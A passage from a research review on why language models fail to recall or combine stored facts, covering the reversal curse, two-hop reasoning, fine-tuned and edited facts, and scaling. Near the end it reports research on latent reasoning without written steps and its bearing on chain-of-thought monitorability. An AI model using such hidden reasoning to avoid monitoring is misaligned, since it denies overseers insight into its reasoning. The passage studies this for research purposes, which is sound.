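The first term is the change that would improve $a$. The second comes from $b$, and its size depends on how much the two names activate the same units. For example, $a$ could be Mary Stone and $b$ Mary Smith, with activation vectors of length 1 and a dot product of 0.5. Everything the model learns about Mary Smith then also changes its output for Mary Stone by half as much, though sharing a first name shouldn't have this effect.

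The experiments fit this explanation. Performance dropped when more entities shared each first or last name, and with 20 entities per name some of the deeper models scored nearly zero. The models without names did well even with 18 layers, so depth alone doesn't explain the drop. Widening the layers helped only a little. A memory layer, which is a very wide layer in which each input activates only a few units, helped much more because it effectively gives every name its own vector. A recognition module of ordinary layers with almost the same number of parameters did considerably worse, so the gain didn't come only from adding parameters.

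Memory layers in a standard next-token transformer did not produce any reversal. Inconsistency is therefore a more basic obstacle than entanglement, and removing entanglement helps only once the model uses the same representation for both roles.

Wang and Sun acknowledge that they had to specify by hand where in the network the concepts should form, and that the memory layer works because each name in the data belongs to exactly one entity. The memory layer would be a hindrance if "Lennon" and "the performer of Imagine" had to lead to the same concept.

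### Information that no task has used yet

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, offer a broader explanation that covers both role and task format. In the 1920s, psychologists found that rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored food and water in a maze, but went straight to them when they later needed them. The rats had learned something they had no use for at the time. Lampinen and colleagues argue that neural networks mostly fail at this, because training stores information in a form that serves the current task, and the network can use it in a later task only if that task provides similar cues.

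On this view, the reversal curse is only one example of a broader problem, as their codebook experiment shows. Each of 4,096 codebooks replaces 40 symbols with other symbols. Some training documents list a codebook's replacements, some use it to encode a message, and some do both. For certain codebooks, the researchers left some symbols out of every encoded message but kept them in the lists. The model could recite the replacements for these symbols, and could encode messages with them when the list was in the prompt. Without the list, it failed almost completely at encoding them. Reciting and encoding both go from the original symbol to its replacement, so direction-specific storage can't explain the failure.

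Lampinen and colleagues then added relevant training documents to the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones. This largely solved both the codebook task and a reversal task. Irrelevant documents alone did not help. The models also needed practice at using information from the prompt. When the training documents never showed a fact and its use side by side, accuracy was only about 12% on reversals and 6% on codebooks, even with the right document in the prompt.

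In a maze task modeled on the rat experiments, agents had often passed certain objects but had never had to find them. Retrieving earlier episodes helped the agents reach these objects, but they still did much worse than with familiar goals.

A model can be expected to use a fact that is in its prompt, so the experiments are useful mainly for showing that the model lacks neither the information nor the skill to use it. The researchers chose the relevant document themselves, so the experiments don't test a hard part of the problem, which is finding that document. A chain of thought can't fully replace supplying the document, because the model must first recall the right fact. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) notes Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a chain of thought did not make reversed search possible.

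In the reversal task, the training data contained 20,000 facts and the reverse of all but 200, yet the model could not supply the missing reversals. Wang and Sun's models without names learned reversal from similar data. Those models trained for three million steps and differed in several other ways, and neither paper tests which difference matters.

### When separate facts form a map

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model that memorizes separate links sometimes also learns how they fit together. Training can therefore store more than the task requires.

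They distinguish two ways to store the fact that $v$ follows $u$. In associative memory, the vectors $\Phi(u)$ and $\Phi(v)$ are arbitrary, and a weight matrix $W$ holds the link between them. In geometric memory, the vectors themselves hold it:

$$\text{associative: } \Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v) \qquad\qquad \text{geometric: } \Phi(u)^{\top} \Phi(v)$$

The main test uses a graph in which many separate paths lead outward from one center. The model memorizes every link between neighboring nodes. On 75% of the paths, it also practices naming the first node after the center when given the node at the far end. If the model used associative memory, storing each link separately, this task would take up to ten lookups in a row on the remaining paths, and the model gets no training on the steps in between. Yet transformers did far better than chance on those paths, sometimes reaching 100% accuracy,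 on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. The vectors for nodes on the same path had moved close together, so a single comparison was enough. This clustering appeared even in models trained only on the links, without the path task.

A small example shows how links can produce such a map. Take "Imagine", Lennon and Ono, in that order, with links between neighbors in both directions. The table of links is the sum of two patterns:

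$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.35&0.5&0.35\\0.5&0.71&0.5\\0.35&0.5&0.35 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.35&0.5&-0.35\\0.5&-0.71&0.5\\-0.35&0.5&-0.35 \end{pmatrix}$$

A lookup table needs both patterns. A model that mostly keeps the first pattern gives "Ono" a score of 0.35 after "Imagine", although the two never occurred together. It also gives "Lennon" a high score after his own name, which real models learn to suppress. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that training very simple networks favors the broad patterns of a graph over the fine ones. They suspect that transformers do something similar, mixed with associative memory.

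The researchers can't fully explain why the geometry forms. When they freeze the vectors, the same small models can fit the links as a lookup table. On small graphs, a lookup table forms in two training steps, while the geometry takes about 100. The geometry also saves little storage on sparse graphs like this one.

Purely geometric memory would also rule out the reversal curse, since $\Phi(u)^{\top}\Phi(v)$ is the same in both directions. But on large graphs, the models could solve the path task only after training on every link in both directions. On small graphs, they formed a geometry without the reversed links. Evidently, being able to adjust its vectors isn't enough to keep a model from storing links by direction on large graphs.

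The facts in the reversal experiments may have no wider structure for a model to map. An invented composer and the title of his one work form an isolated pair, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider associative memory enough to explain facts that don't connect. Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in a dataset about categories. An ordinary model did fairly well on reversed facts when related entities shared many attributes, as birds share wings, and did worse when these shared cues were reduced.

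It's less clear how far the geometry would help with real questions. Closeness indicates that "Imagine" and Ono are related but not how, and the links in these graphs aren't labeled with relations such as "performer" or "spouse". Each node is also a single token, so the models don't have to assemble an entity from overlapping names, which is where Wang and Sun's next-token models failed. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say that the extension to natural language is far from trivial.

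In ordinary training text, Lennon appears in many different wordings, as subject and as object, among many connected facts. Someone mentioned in a single document has none of these advantages, except whatever carries over from how the model learned about people like Lennon. In the biographies, this carryover was large for facts tested in the trained direction. It would help explain why question wording made so little difference in the commercial models Calderon and colleagues tested, but not why those models still failed to recall some facts they could complete in the original passage.

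## Why do facts added by fine-tuning combine so poorly?

Many experiments on why models fail to use stored knowledge add invented facts by fine-tuning, so that the model can't answer correctly from earlier knowledge. These facts may behave differently from facts learned in pretraining. Each one typically appears in a few dozen similar sentences about someone the model has never encountered. If invented facts fail for reasons that don't apply to pretrained facts, these experiments are weak evidence about knowledge from pretraining.

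### Two invented facts

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing." They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on questions about both facts in every pair, with 30 wordings of each question. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question (where was Russ's spouse born?), answered both with and without a chain of thought. They then tested the models on the two-hop question for the other 243 pairs.

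All four models learned the individual facts and did well on the two-hop questions with a chain of thought. Without one, their accuracy was no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the loss on the right answers was nearly identical to the loss on answers shuffled among the questions, so these models did not assign even slightly more probability to the right city.

The researchers then tried two remedies on Llama 3 8B. To put the facts in a usable order, they trained only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, then trained all layers on the two-hop questions. The loss stayed close to chance. They also point out that if each fact were stored in a random layer, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, so accuracy should be around 50% if layer order were the only problem.

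The other remedy was an extra training objective that rewarded the model for representing Hay in layer 10 at the end of "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this for the chains whose two-hop questions it trained on, but not for the test chains. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model could have found the birthplace if Hay had appeared in time.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the vector from which the model produces "Hay" is unsuitable as input to another lookup, which would make it a context-bound representation. The model may also have had too little practice combining facts. The test facts never appeared in two-hop training questions, and the other chains supplied only one such question for every two facts, far fewer than small models trained from scratch need. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* likewise finds that a transformer must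 learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without a chain of thought.

Llama did answer some of the test questions when each training document contained both facts of a chain. But it may not have combined the facts, because in such a document the city name "Showing" comes after "Russ" as well as after "Hay", so next-token training can link Russ directly to the city. Llama also answered some questions without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts along with those of ten other chains.

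### From a curse to a mixed result

In a 2025 revision of the paper, Balesni and colleagues added an experiment that combines a synthetic fact with a natural one. They wrote 17 small sets of facts, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", that connect fictional people to real things. After fine-tuning on one set, Llama 3 8B had to answer questions that also required a fact from pretraining, such as who created Scala.

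Without a chain of thought, the model correctly answered about 20% of the questions that combined a synthetic fact with a natural one. When asked directly, it knew only about 65% of the natural facts, so it combined roughly three in ten of the pairs it could have combined. Learning rate, training length and paraphrasing did not explain the difference between this result and the result for all-synthetic chains.

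This result changed the paper's conclusion. The first version described a complete failure and suggested that it might be a fundamental limitation, like the reversal curse, which could make AI agents easier to oversee because they would have to write out their plans. The revised title refers to lessons from studying two-hop reasoning instead of a curse. The revised version describes models as "undeniably capable" of combining facts internally, and warns that artificial training setups can cause spurious failures, much as shortcuts can cause spurious successes.

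The revised version does not explain why one natural fact makes such a difference. If fine-tuning always stored facts in an unusable form, the mixed pairs should fail too. But the two experiments also differ in the bridge entity. The model knows Scala from a great deal of text, whereas it knows Hay, whose name is also an ordinary English word, from two invented facts. The failure may therefore depend more on whether the bridge entity is familiar than on how many facts are synthetic. Connecting two synthetic facts through a real city would help separate these explanations.

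### Which layers hold a new fact

The natural fact can come first or second in the chain, and Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tested both orders in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. In one dataset, OLMo 7B learned facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and had to name the language people speak in John Doe's city. In the other, it learned facts such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and had to name the mayor of the city that contains Sensoji temple. Each dataset had 20 names and 20 cities.

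They looked for three kinds of components, where a component is an attention head or MLP at a particular layer and token position:

- **Informative components** store the new fact.
- **Upstream components** turn the prompt into the input that retrieves it.
- **Downstream components** turn the retrieved fact into the answer.

To identify an informative component $C$, they ask how much the answer improves if only that component gets its fine-tuned weights:

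$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R$$

Here $R$ is the log-probability of the right answer in the original model, $W_C$ is the component's original weights, and $W'_C$ is its fine-tuned weights. A downstream component, with its original weights, improves the answer when its input comes from the fine-tuned model. An upstream component becomes more important to the answer once the layers above it have their fine-tuned weights. Feng and colleagues estimate all three effects from gradients.

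For John Doe's language, the informative components were mainly MLPs in the early and middle layers at his name, and the downstream components were in the late layers at the last token. For the temple's mayor, the upstream components were the early and middle MLPs at the temple's name, and the new fact was in the late layers at the last token, where some attention heads also stored facts. *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, which copies selected fine-tuned weights into the pretrained model, also finds two retrieval pathways, one at the entity's name and one at the final token. Either pathway can be enough, but sometimes the model needs both.

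Feng and colleagues tested these locations by freezing some of the layers during fine-tuning. The table shows how many of the 19 wrong options, on average, the model rated above the right one. A random ranking would give 9.5.

| Layers that could change | Language of John Doe's city | Mayor of the temple's city |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Last 8 only | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| First 24 only | 0.1 | 6.6 |
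| None | 9.3 | 9.5 |

The model learned the new facts perfectly in each of the first three rows, so a direct question does not reveal whether a fact is in a layer where it can be combined with others. The results support the idea that facts have to be in the right order, and they cast doubt on one of Balesni and colleagues' remedies, which put the birthplaces in layers 12 to 24 of a 32-layer model. Those layers may have been too low for a second hop.

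The first row also complicates the explanation based on practice. Small models trained from scratch could not use a fact as a second hop unless their training had included practice combining it with other facts. OLMo often could after fine-tuning on the fact alone. Fine-tuning evidently wrote a usable copy of the fact into its late layers. The effect was weaker in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B, especially for second hops, and appeared only at certain learning rates.

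### Why the order of training matters

Feng and colleagues propose that a model learns to use facts in this way when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already stored. If it has stored that John Doe lives in Tokyo, training on "John Doe speaks Japanese" can strengthen a route from the stored city to the language. If the sentence about Japanese comes first, the model has no stored city to use and can only memorize the language as a separate fact about him.

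To test this, they assigned an animal to each city and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo on both kinds of sentence for 80 people, then on only the city sentences for 20 new people. OLMo inferred the new people's animals much better when the earlier training had put the city sentences first, or mixed the two kinds, than when all the animal sentences had come first. It had learned the training sentences with all three orderings.

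They also isolated what the model learned from the animal sentences. Let $W_F$ be the weights after training on the cities, $W_{F,A}$ the weights after further training on the animals, and $W_{F'}$ the weights of a separate copy that learned different cities for the same people. They then computed

$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{F'} + (W_{F,A} - W_F)$$

If the change in parentheses contains a general route from cities to animals, the combined model should give the animals that match the new cities. It did, and the average rank of those animals was 1.1, compared with 9.1 before the change. With a change learned from the animal sentences alone, without the cities, the average rank was 8.4. But the successful change also carried over some of the old animals, so the model had memorized part of what it learned.

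The effect of order was less consistent in the other three models, and even OLMo inferred a few animals after training in the wrong order, so some other mechanism must also contribute. Still, this explanation suggests that pretraining has an advantage, because a model in pretraining often learns about a city long before it sees another consequence of living there.

### One mechanism for valid and invalid conclusions

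A model can also infer too much from new facts. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the same mechanism produces both valid generalization and hallucination. They call it out-of-context reasoning because the model draws conclusions from training facts that are not in the prompt.

The study taught five models where fictional people live and, for a fifth of the people, which language they speak. The models then had to give the other people's languages. Other datasets paired facts with no real connection, such as a country and a programming language, or a sport and a type of music. The measure was again the average number of wrong options ranked above the right one, this time out of nine.

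The average was between 0 and 0.13 for real pairs of cities and languages, and between 0.15 and 4.55 for the artificial pairs. Huang and colleagues conclude that models readily learn connections that make no causal sense, sometimes from only four examples of each.

The evidence is uneven, though. Five of the ten options were of the right type, so a model that knew only that the answer must be a programming language would average 2. The models averaged below 2 in 17 of the 20 tests with artificial pairs, but in two of those the average was above 1.6. "Hallucination" is also a questionable term for some of the successes. If Java is the only programming language that the training data links to people living in a certain country, it is reasonable to guess that the next person there codes in Java too. The model doesn't know that the pattern is a coincidence.

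Their mathematical explanation uses the same preference for a small nuclear norm as the identity-bridge theory. Suppose Alice and Raul both live in Paris, and the model has learned that Alice speaks French. A simplified table has a column for each person and rows for "Paris" and "French". Every entry is 1 except the one for Raul's French, which the training data leaves open. As with the married couples in that theory, filling the gap with a 1 lowers the norm, so training favors the table where Raul speaks French. The calculation is the same if "French" is replaced with "Java". The preference arises because attention multiplies two separately trained matrices. When Huang and colleagues replaced these with a single matrix in a one-layer model, it could no longer make the inference. Such a model favors a small sum of squared entries, which is 3 if the gap stays at zero and 4 if it is filled.

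The chains about Russ and Hay have no such pattern. Only Russ is married to Hay, so nothing the model learns about anyone else's spouse and birthplace helps it with Russ's chain. A model can therefore generalize quickly across people who share a fact and still fail to connect two facts that occur in only one chain.

### The same information in the prompt

If fine-tuning leaves useful conclusions implicit, one remedy is to write them out before training. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) first compared what Gemini 1.5 Flash could infer from a dataset after being fine-tuned on it with what it could infer when the dataset was in its prompt. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model did worse with longer prompts.

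The model answered reversed questions about the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse* almost perfectly when the data was in its prompt. After fine-tuning on the same data, it scored close to zero, even though it only had to rate the right name above three others. It failed because some celebrities' names had appeared after their descriptions in training, and it always rated those names higher, whatever the question.

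Putting the facts in the prompt also worked much better than fine-tuning on syllogisms, such as inferring "all troff are yomp" from "all troff are glon" and "all glon are yomp". The advantage was smaller on a larger set of facts about a hierarchy of made-up categories. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals there, perhaps because related facts offered other clues. Neither method worked well when the only thing the training data said about a category was its parent.

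Lampinen and colleagues then used a language model to generate statements that followed from the training data, and added them to the fine-tuning set. Some were rephrasings or reversals of a single sentence. For others, they gave the model the whole dataset, and it connected one document with the rest. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set largely closed the gap, and in many tests it did better than putting the original data in the prompt.

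The added statements all followed from the existing data, so the problem was not missing information. But instead of learning to combine stored facts, the model may have just stored the conclusions as additional facts, much as reverse training supplies the missing direction. The researchers tested only one model and mostly used nonsense words, which may make reasoning harder.

### Edited facts and their consequences

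Knowledge editing changes a single fact directly in the weights, so it provides a separate test. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark of 5,000 edits to measure whether the consequences of each edited fact change too. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe, the model should now name Prince as Carminowe's sibling. It should also include Carminowe's profession among those of Prince's siblings, and list Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince). It should still correctly name Prince's sister and mother.

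Three popular editing methods reliably changed the target fact in five models but did poorly on most of these tests. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better, though far from perfectly. Cohen and colleagues also found that larger models handled the consequences of an edit better, and that edits to well-known entities caused more logical errors.

Later papers disagree about which consequences are hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) says that edited models do worst on two-hop questions and get worse as the number of steps grows. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical consequences, such as the reverse sibling relation, the hardest.

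*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) relates success to the gradients of the facts. If $g_e$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the edited fact and a related one, a small training step of size $\eta$ on the edit changes the log-probability of the related fact by about

$$\eta\, g_e \cdot g_r$$

Editing a fact therefore carries over to a consequence only to the extent that the consequence depends on the same weights in the same way. The paper finds that the consequence tends to follow the edit better when the gradients for the fact and the consequence are more similar.

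The layer where a fact is edited also matters. Hase and colleagues found that an edit could succeed at almost any layer, but they measured only the edited fact itself. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* reports that generalization drops sharply when the edit is in a late layer, and that such edits can come too late for the next reasoning step to use them. Feng and colleagues' freezing experiment also suggests that the layer matters, and they recommend editing a fact throughout the network.

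However, editing facts about real people adds a difficulty that doesn't arise with invented people. If a model has separately stored which country the footballer Lionel Messi lives in, changing his team leaves the stored country unchanged. The model may then give the old country even if it could have worked out the new one. A ripple effect can therefore fail either because the model still recalls an old fact or because it cannot use the new one.

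### Invented facts as evidence about pretraining

Pretraining can also leave facts hard to use. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could memorize biographies during pretraining and still fail to answer questions about them, and influence functions showed the reversal asymmetry in pretrained models. For these failures, synthetic facts seem to be a reasonable guide to natural ones.

Facts added by fine-tuning are a much poorer guide for two-hop queries. Some combinations succeeded when just one of the two facts was natural, and *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answers 60% of two-hop questions about natural facts without a chain of thought. The complete failure in *The Two-Hop Curse* therefore can't be a general property of transformers.

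Natural facts also differ from one another. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, distinguish "active" facts, which support further learning, from "inert" ones, which a model can recall but not build on. They took a relation the model knew, such as which continent a place is in, and assigned a random word to each answer, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned the model on the words for some of the places and tested whether it gave the right word for the others.

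Across 70 relations in 11 models, the best predictor was how well a linear probe could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the pretrained model's vector for the subject. The correlation within each model was between 0.87 and 0.92. It stayed at or above 0.70 after controlling for how well the model recalled the relation, how often its subjects appeared in pretraining text, and the numbers of answers and training examples.

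Part of this correlation is expected, since the probe and the fine-tuned model both learn to sort the same subjects into the same groups. The model may also group Munich with Paris because their vectors are similar, without retrieving "Europe". But the result shows that a model that can recall a natural fact can't always build on it.

The failures with synthetic facts are probably most relevant to facts about obscure people and places. A person the model has read about in only one or two documents resembles Hay more than Scala, even though the model learned about that person in pretraining.

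## Which of these failures shrink in larger models?

Most controlled experiments on unused knowledge tested small models, and models have since grown a great deal. "Larger" can mean more parameters in each layer, more layers or more training text, and companies usually increase all three together. Which of these should help depends on the mechanism behind the failure.

### What each mechanism predicts

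If a model stores each direction of a fact separately, extra parameters give it room for more entries but don't lead it to create the reversed ones. Extra layers shouldn't matter, but greater width may hurt slightly. In the simple model that also uses its token vectors to score the next token, learning "A is B" gives the reverse fact a small boost that is inversely proportional to the width, so a model four times as wide should get a quarter of the boost.

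More text should help only where it states the fact in reverse. If a share $r$ of all statements of a fact are in reverse order and the text states the fact $n$ times, the chance that the model sees at least one reversed statement is

$$1 - (1-r)^n$$

With $r$ at 2%, this is 18% for a fact stated 10 times and 87% for a fact stated 100 times. More text should therefore shrink the reversal curse for well-known facts first. A training objective that covers both directions should remove most of it at any model size.

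If two-hop queries fail because the model resolves the bridge entity too late, extra layers might help, but only if $b$, the layer at which the model resolves that entity, grows more slowly with depth than $s$, the last layer at which the second lookup can begin. The second lookup requires $b$ to be less than $s$. Suppose both are proportional to the number of layers $L$, with $b = 0.4L$ and $s = 0.35L$. Then $b$ exceeds $s$ at any depth, so an 80-layer model fails on the same queries as a 32-layer model. More parameters or training text would help if they let the model recognize an entity in fewer layers.

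If the upper layers have had too little training on combining facts, the total amount of text matters less than the number of combinations it contains per fact. Text about new people may leave this ratio unchanged because it adds both facts and combinations, while text that uses known facts in new combinations raises the ratio. Extra layers provide more places to store a second copy of a fact, but training still has to put the copy there. A larger model could also use its extra parameters to memorize combinations one by one.

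Context-bound representations should become less of a problem when the training text presents a fact, or enough similar facts, in more wordings and roles. Wider layers might reduce interference between similar names. Extra layers could hurt by increasing the distance between the layers that recognize a name and those that prepare to produce it.

All four mechanisms therefore predict that the content of the training text matters more than the number of parameters. The best commercial models are hard to use as evidence, because their developers publish neither the training text nor the parameter count.

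### Larger models store more than they recall

Calderon and colleagues tested Gemma 3 models on WikiProfile, which distinguishes facts a model hasn't encoded from facts it has encoded but can't recall. The share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter one, but recall failures became more common as the models grew. At their peak, recall failures affected 40% of all facts without a chain of thought and 33% with one.

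Those figures make recall look worse than it is. The smallest model encodes only about 15% of the facts, so its recall failures can't exceed 15% of the total. A fairer measure is the share of encoded facts that a model recalls directly. In the published results, this share is 47% for Gemma 3 27B, 61% for GPT-5.2, 65% for GPT-5 and 74% for Gemini 3 Pro. The three commercial models are presumably much larger than Gemma. They also encode more of the obscure facts that are hardest to recall, so this measure may still understate their progress.

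Recall therefore seems to improve, but more slowly than storage, and it isn't clear that size is the reason. Google trained the largest Gemma 3 model on 14 trillion tokens and the smallest on 2 trillion, so even within this family, more parameters came with more text. GPT-5.2 also does slightly worse than the older GPT-5.

Results on the reversal curse are largely consistent with direction-specific storage. In the experiment with invented celebrities, where the training text stated each fact in only one order, all four sizes of GPT-3 failed almost completely on reversed questions. On Wikipedia facts, which the training text often states in both orders, the gap is much smaller but remains. Of the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested, all but Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled fewer facts on reverse questions than on direct ones.

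Obscure facts also remain harder to recall, even in a model that encodes nearly all of them. In Gemini 3 Pro, a chain of thought raised recall by 20.1 points for facts from the least visited pages and by 11.3 points for facts from the most visited, which narrowed the gap from 21.4 points to 12.5. A gap like this could arise because obscure facts appear in fewer wordings or because they are less often stated in reverse, and the benchmark doesn't separate these explanations.

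### Two and three hops without a chain of thought

Performance on two-hop queries improves much more. The 60% figure for Gemini 3 Pro comes from a January 2026 experiment that used natural facts and required models to answer immediately. An answer with any other words before it counted as wrong.

Each question starts with a fact whose answer is a number, such as an element's atomic number or someone's age at death, and uses the number to look up something else. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A three-hop question is what the state flower is of the US state whose position in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. Gemini answered this correctly, but it failed when the question used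 nickel's atomic number, 28, instead of Pushkin's age, which makes the state Texas.

The dataset's design makes shortcuts unlikely. Hardly any text connects Tesla's death with radon, so a model is unlikely to have learned a direct association. Every type of question has many possible answers, and always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The dataset also leaves out phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. The questions aren't very diverse, though, since they all come from a modest number of templates.

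GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% and 34%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

Missing facts explain little of this. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the individual facts right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first. The same check wasn't reported for GPT-4, but a model that knew only 80% of the facts could answer about 64% of two-hop questions if it combined them perfectly.

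Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4, so models don't improve steadily from one to the next. Opus 4.5 costs less to use, which may mean it is smaller, but Anthropic hasn't published either model's size.

The drop at four hops is steeper than independent errors would produce. If each additional hop succeeded 60% of the time, Gemini would answer 36% of three-hop questions correctly, which is close to the actual 34%. It would also answer 22% of four-hop questions correctly, but it answers almost none. Perhaps the fourth lookup no longer fits into the remaining layers, or those layers don't hold the facts it needs. The four-hop questions also combine the templates differently, so they may just be harder.

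Another part of the experiment shows that whether lookups must happen in sequence matters more than how many there are. When asked to add two recalled numbers, which a model can look up in parallel, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 89%. When asked to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, accuracy fell to 7.3% for Opus and 36% for Gemini. The extra lookup is easy on its own, but it can't begin until the model has the sum.

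### What filler tokens add

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini are higher because the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler after each question. Without the filler, Gemini scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Repeating the question several times worked about as well as adding the numbers.

Filler text, such as the repeated "Let me think." in the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, can't carry intermediate results and doesn't add depth. If a model can answer a question with filler, its existing layers are enough for that question. Gemini answered some three-hop questions only with filler, so a shortage of layers didn't cause its failures on those questions without filler. The added positions do give the model more places to attempt a lookup while attending to the whole question. That might help if a lookup is unreliable, for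 example because the bridge entity's vector matches the stored key poorly, but nobody examined the internals of these models to check.

The Gemini scores may be inflated because the model has no setting that turns reasoning off. The experimenter supplied the beginning of its reply, gave it 20 worked examples to discourage reasoning, and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. The service that relayed the responses could in principle have left out some hidden reasoning. The experimenter put the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10%.

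Gemini probably didn't use hidden reasoning. It scored at chance on four-hop questions, which hidden reasoning should have made easy, and responses were limited to 20 tokens. This unusual setup could also have lowered the scores. The doubt about hidden reasoning doesn't apply to Opus 4, which did about three times as well as GPT-4 on two-hop questions.

### A two-hop question that 8B models fail

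Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, November 2026) seems to point the other way. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, most of them on a trillion tokens of high-quality web text. Some were transformers, and the others were linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory.

The test gives three people's birth years, then links three more people to them with statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Alice", and asks for the birth year of one of the linked people. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. Every model stayed within five points of that except the 8B transformers, which reached about 50%. If a model either solves a question or guesses, a score of 50% means that it solves a share $q$ given by

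$$q + \frac{1-q}{3} = 0.5$$

so $q$ is only a quarter. Most of even this advantage vanished when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

All the facts are in the prompt, so this tests whether models can combine facts rather than recall them. The models could reliably find a single fact there, answering correctly at least 99% of the time when the prompt stated the birth year directly and contained no unrelated text. The order of the facts also makes combining them fairly easy. Alice's birth year comes before the sentence that links her to Bob, so a model could look up the year while reading that sentence and attach it to Bob. The question would then require only one lookup.

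Commercial models do far better when the facts are in the prompt. In the January 2026 experiment, Opus 4.5 also received tables that listed every possible answer for each hop. When the prompt repeated the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. This task requires only matching exact words, but so does the task with birth years.

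The two results are compatible because the commercial models have probably had far more training, including on tasks that require reasoning. Part 4.2 adds that a model can learn a lot from ordinary text and still be poor at combining facts. Explicit practice can have a much larger effect than size. On a synthetic task that also requires several lookups in a row, transformers with under 100 million parameters quickly became almost perfect when their training included examples of the task from the start. These transformers had an added component that mixes information between neighboring tokens, but the same component didn't make two-hop answers reliable in the 8B models. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends including examples of such tasks early in pretraining, since it is harder to change how a model uses its knowledge after it has acquired most of that knowledge.

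### Mental arithmetic at the end of 2026

The newest results on reasoning without written steps mostly concern mathematics. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes trends found by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release. In one test, models had to solve math problems without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No earlier model in the tests had solved problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes.

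These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the model takes. A 40-minute problem may not take seven times as many sequential steps as a six-minute one, because a model may know a method that a student would have to work out. But the jump is too large to dismiss, and a better memory for obscure facts is unlikely to have produced it.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes of such improvements. It reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model, the model as it stands after pretraining, has a lower perplexity. Some changes in architecture help too. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

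$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the same correlation.

Perplexity falls when a model has more parameters, more layers or better training text. Its correlation with unaided reasoning therefore suggests that such reasoning will keep improving as pretraining does, but doesn't show which of these factors is responsible.

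### Predictions and findings

The table sets the predictions beside the results, including some from smaller controlled experiments.

| Mechanism | More parameters | More layers | More text | Different objective | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction-specific storage | No help | No help | Helps if it states the fact in reverse | Removes most of it | No gain across four GPT-3 sizes on invented facts; a nine-point gap in GPT-5 on Wikipedia facts; masked training largely works |
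| Late resolution | Little help | Helps only if the bridge entity doesn't move up in proportion | May speed up recognition | Little help | Bridge entity at a similar relative depth in Llama 3 8B and 70B; four hops still near chance |
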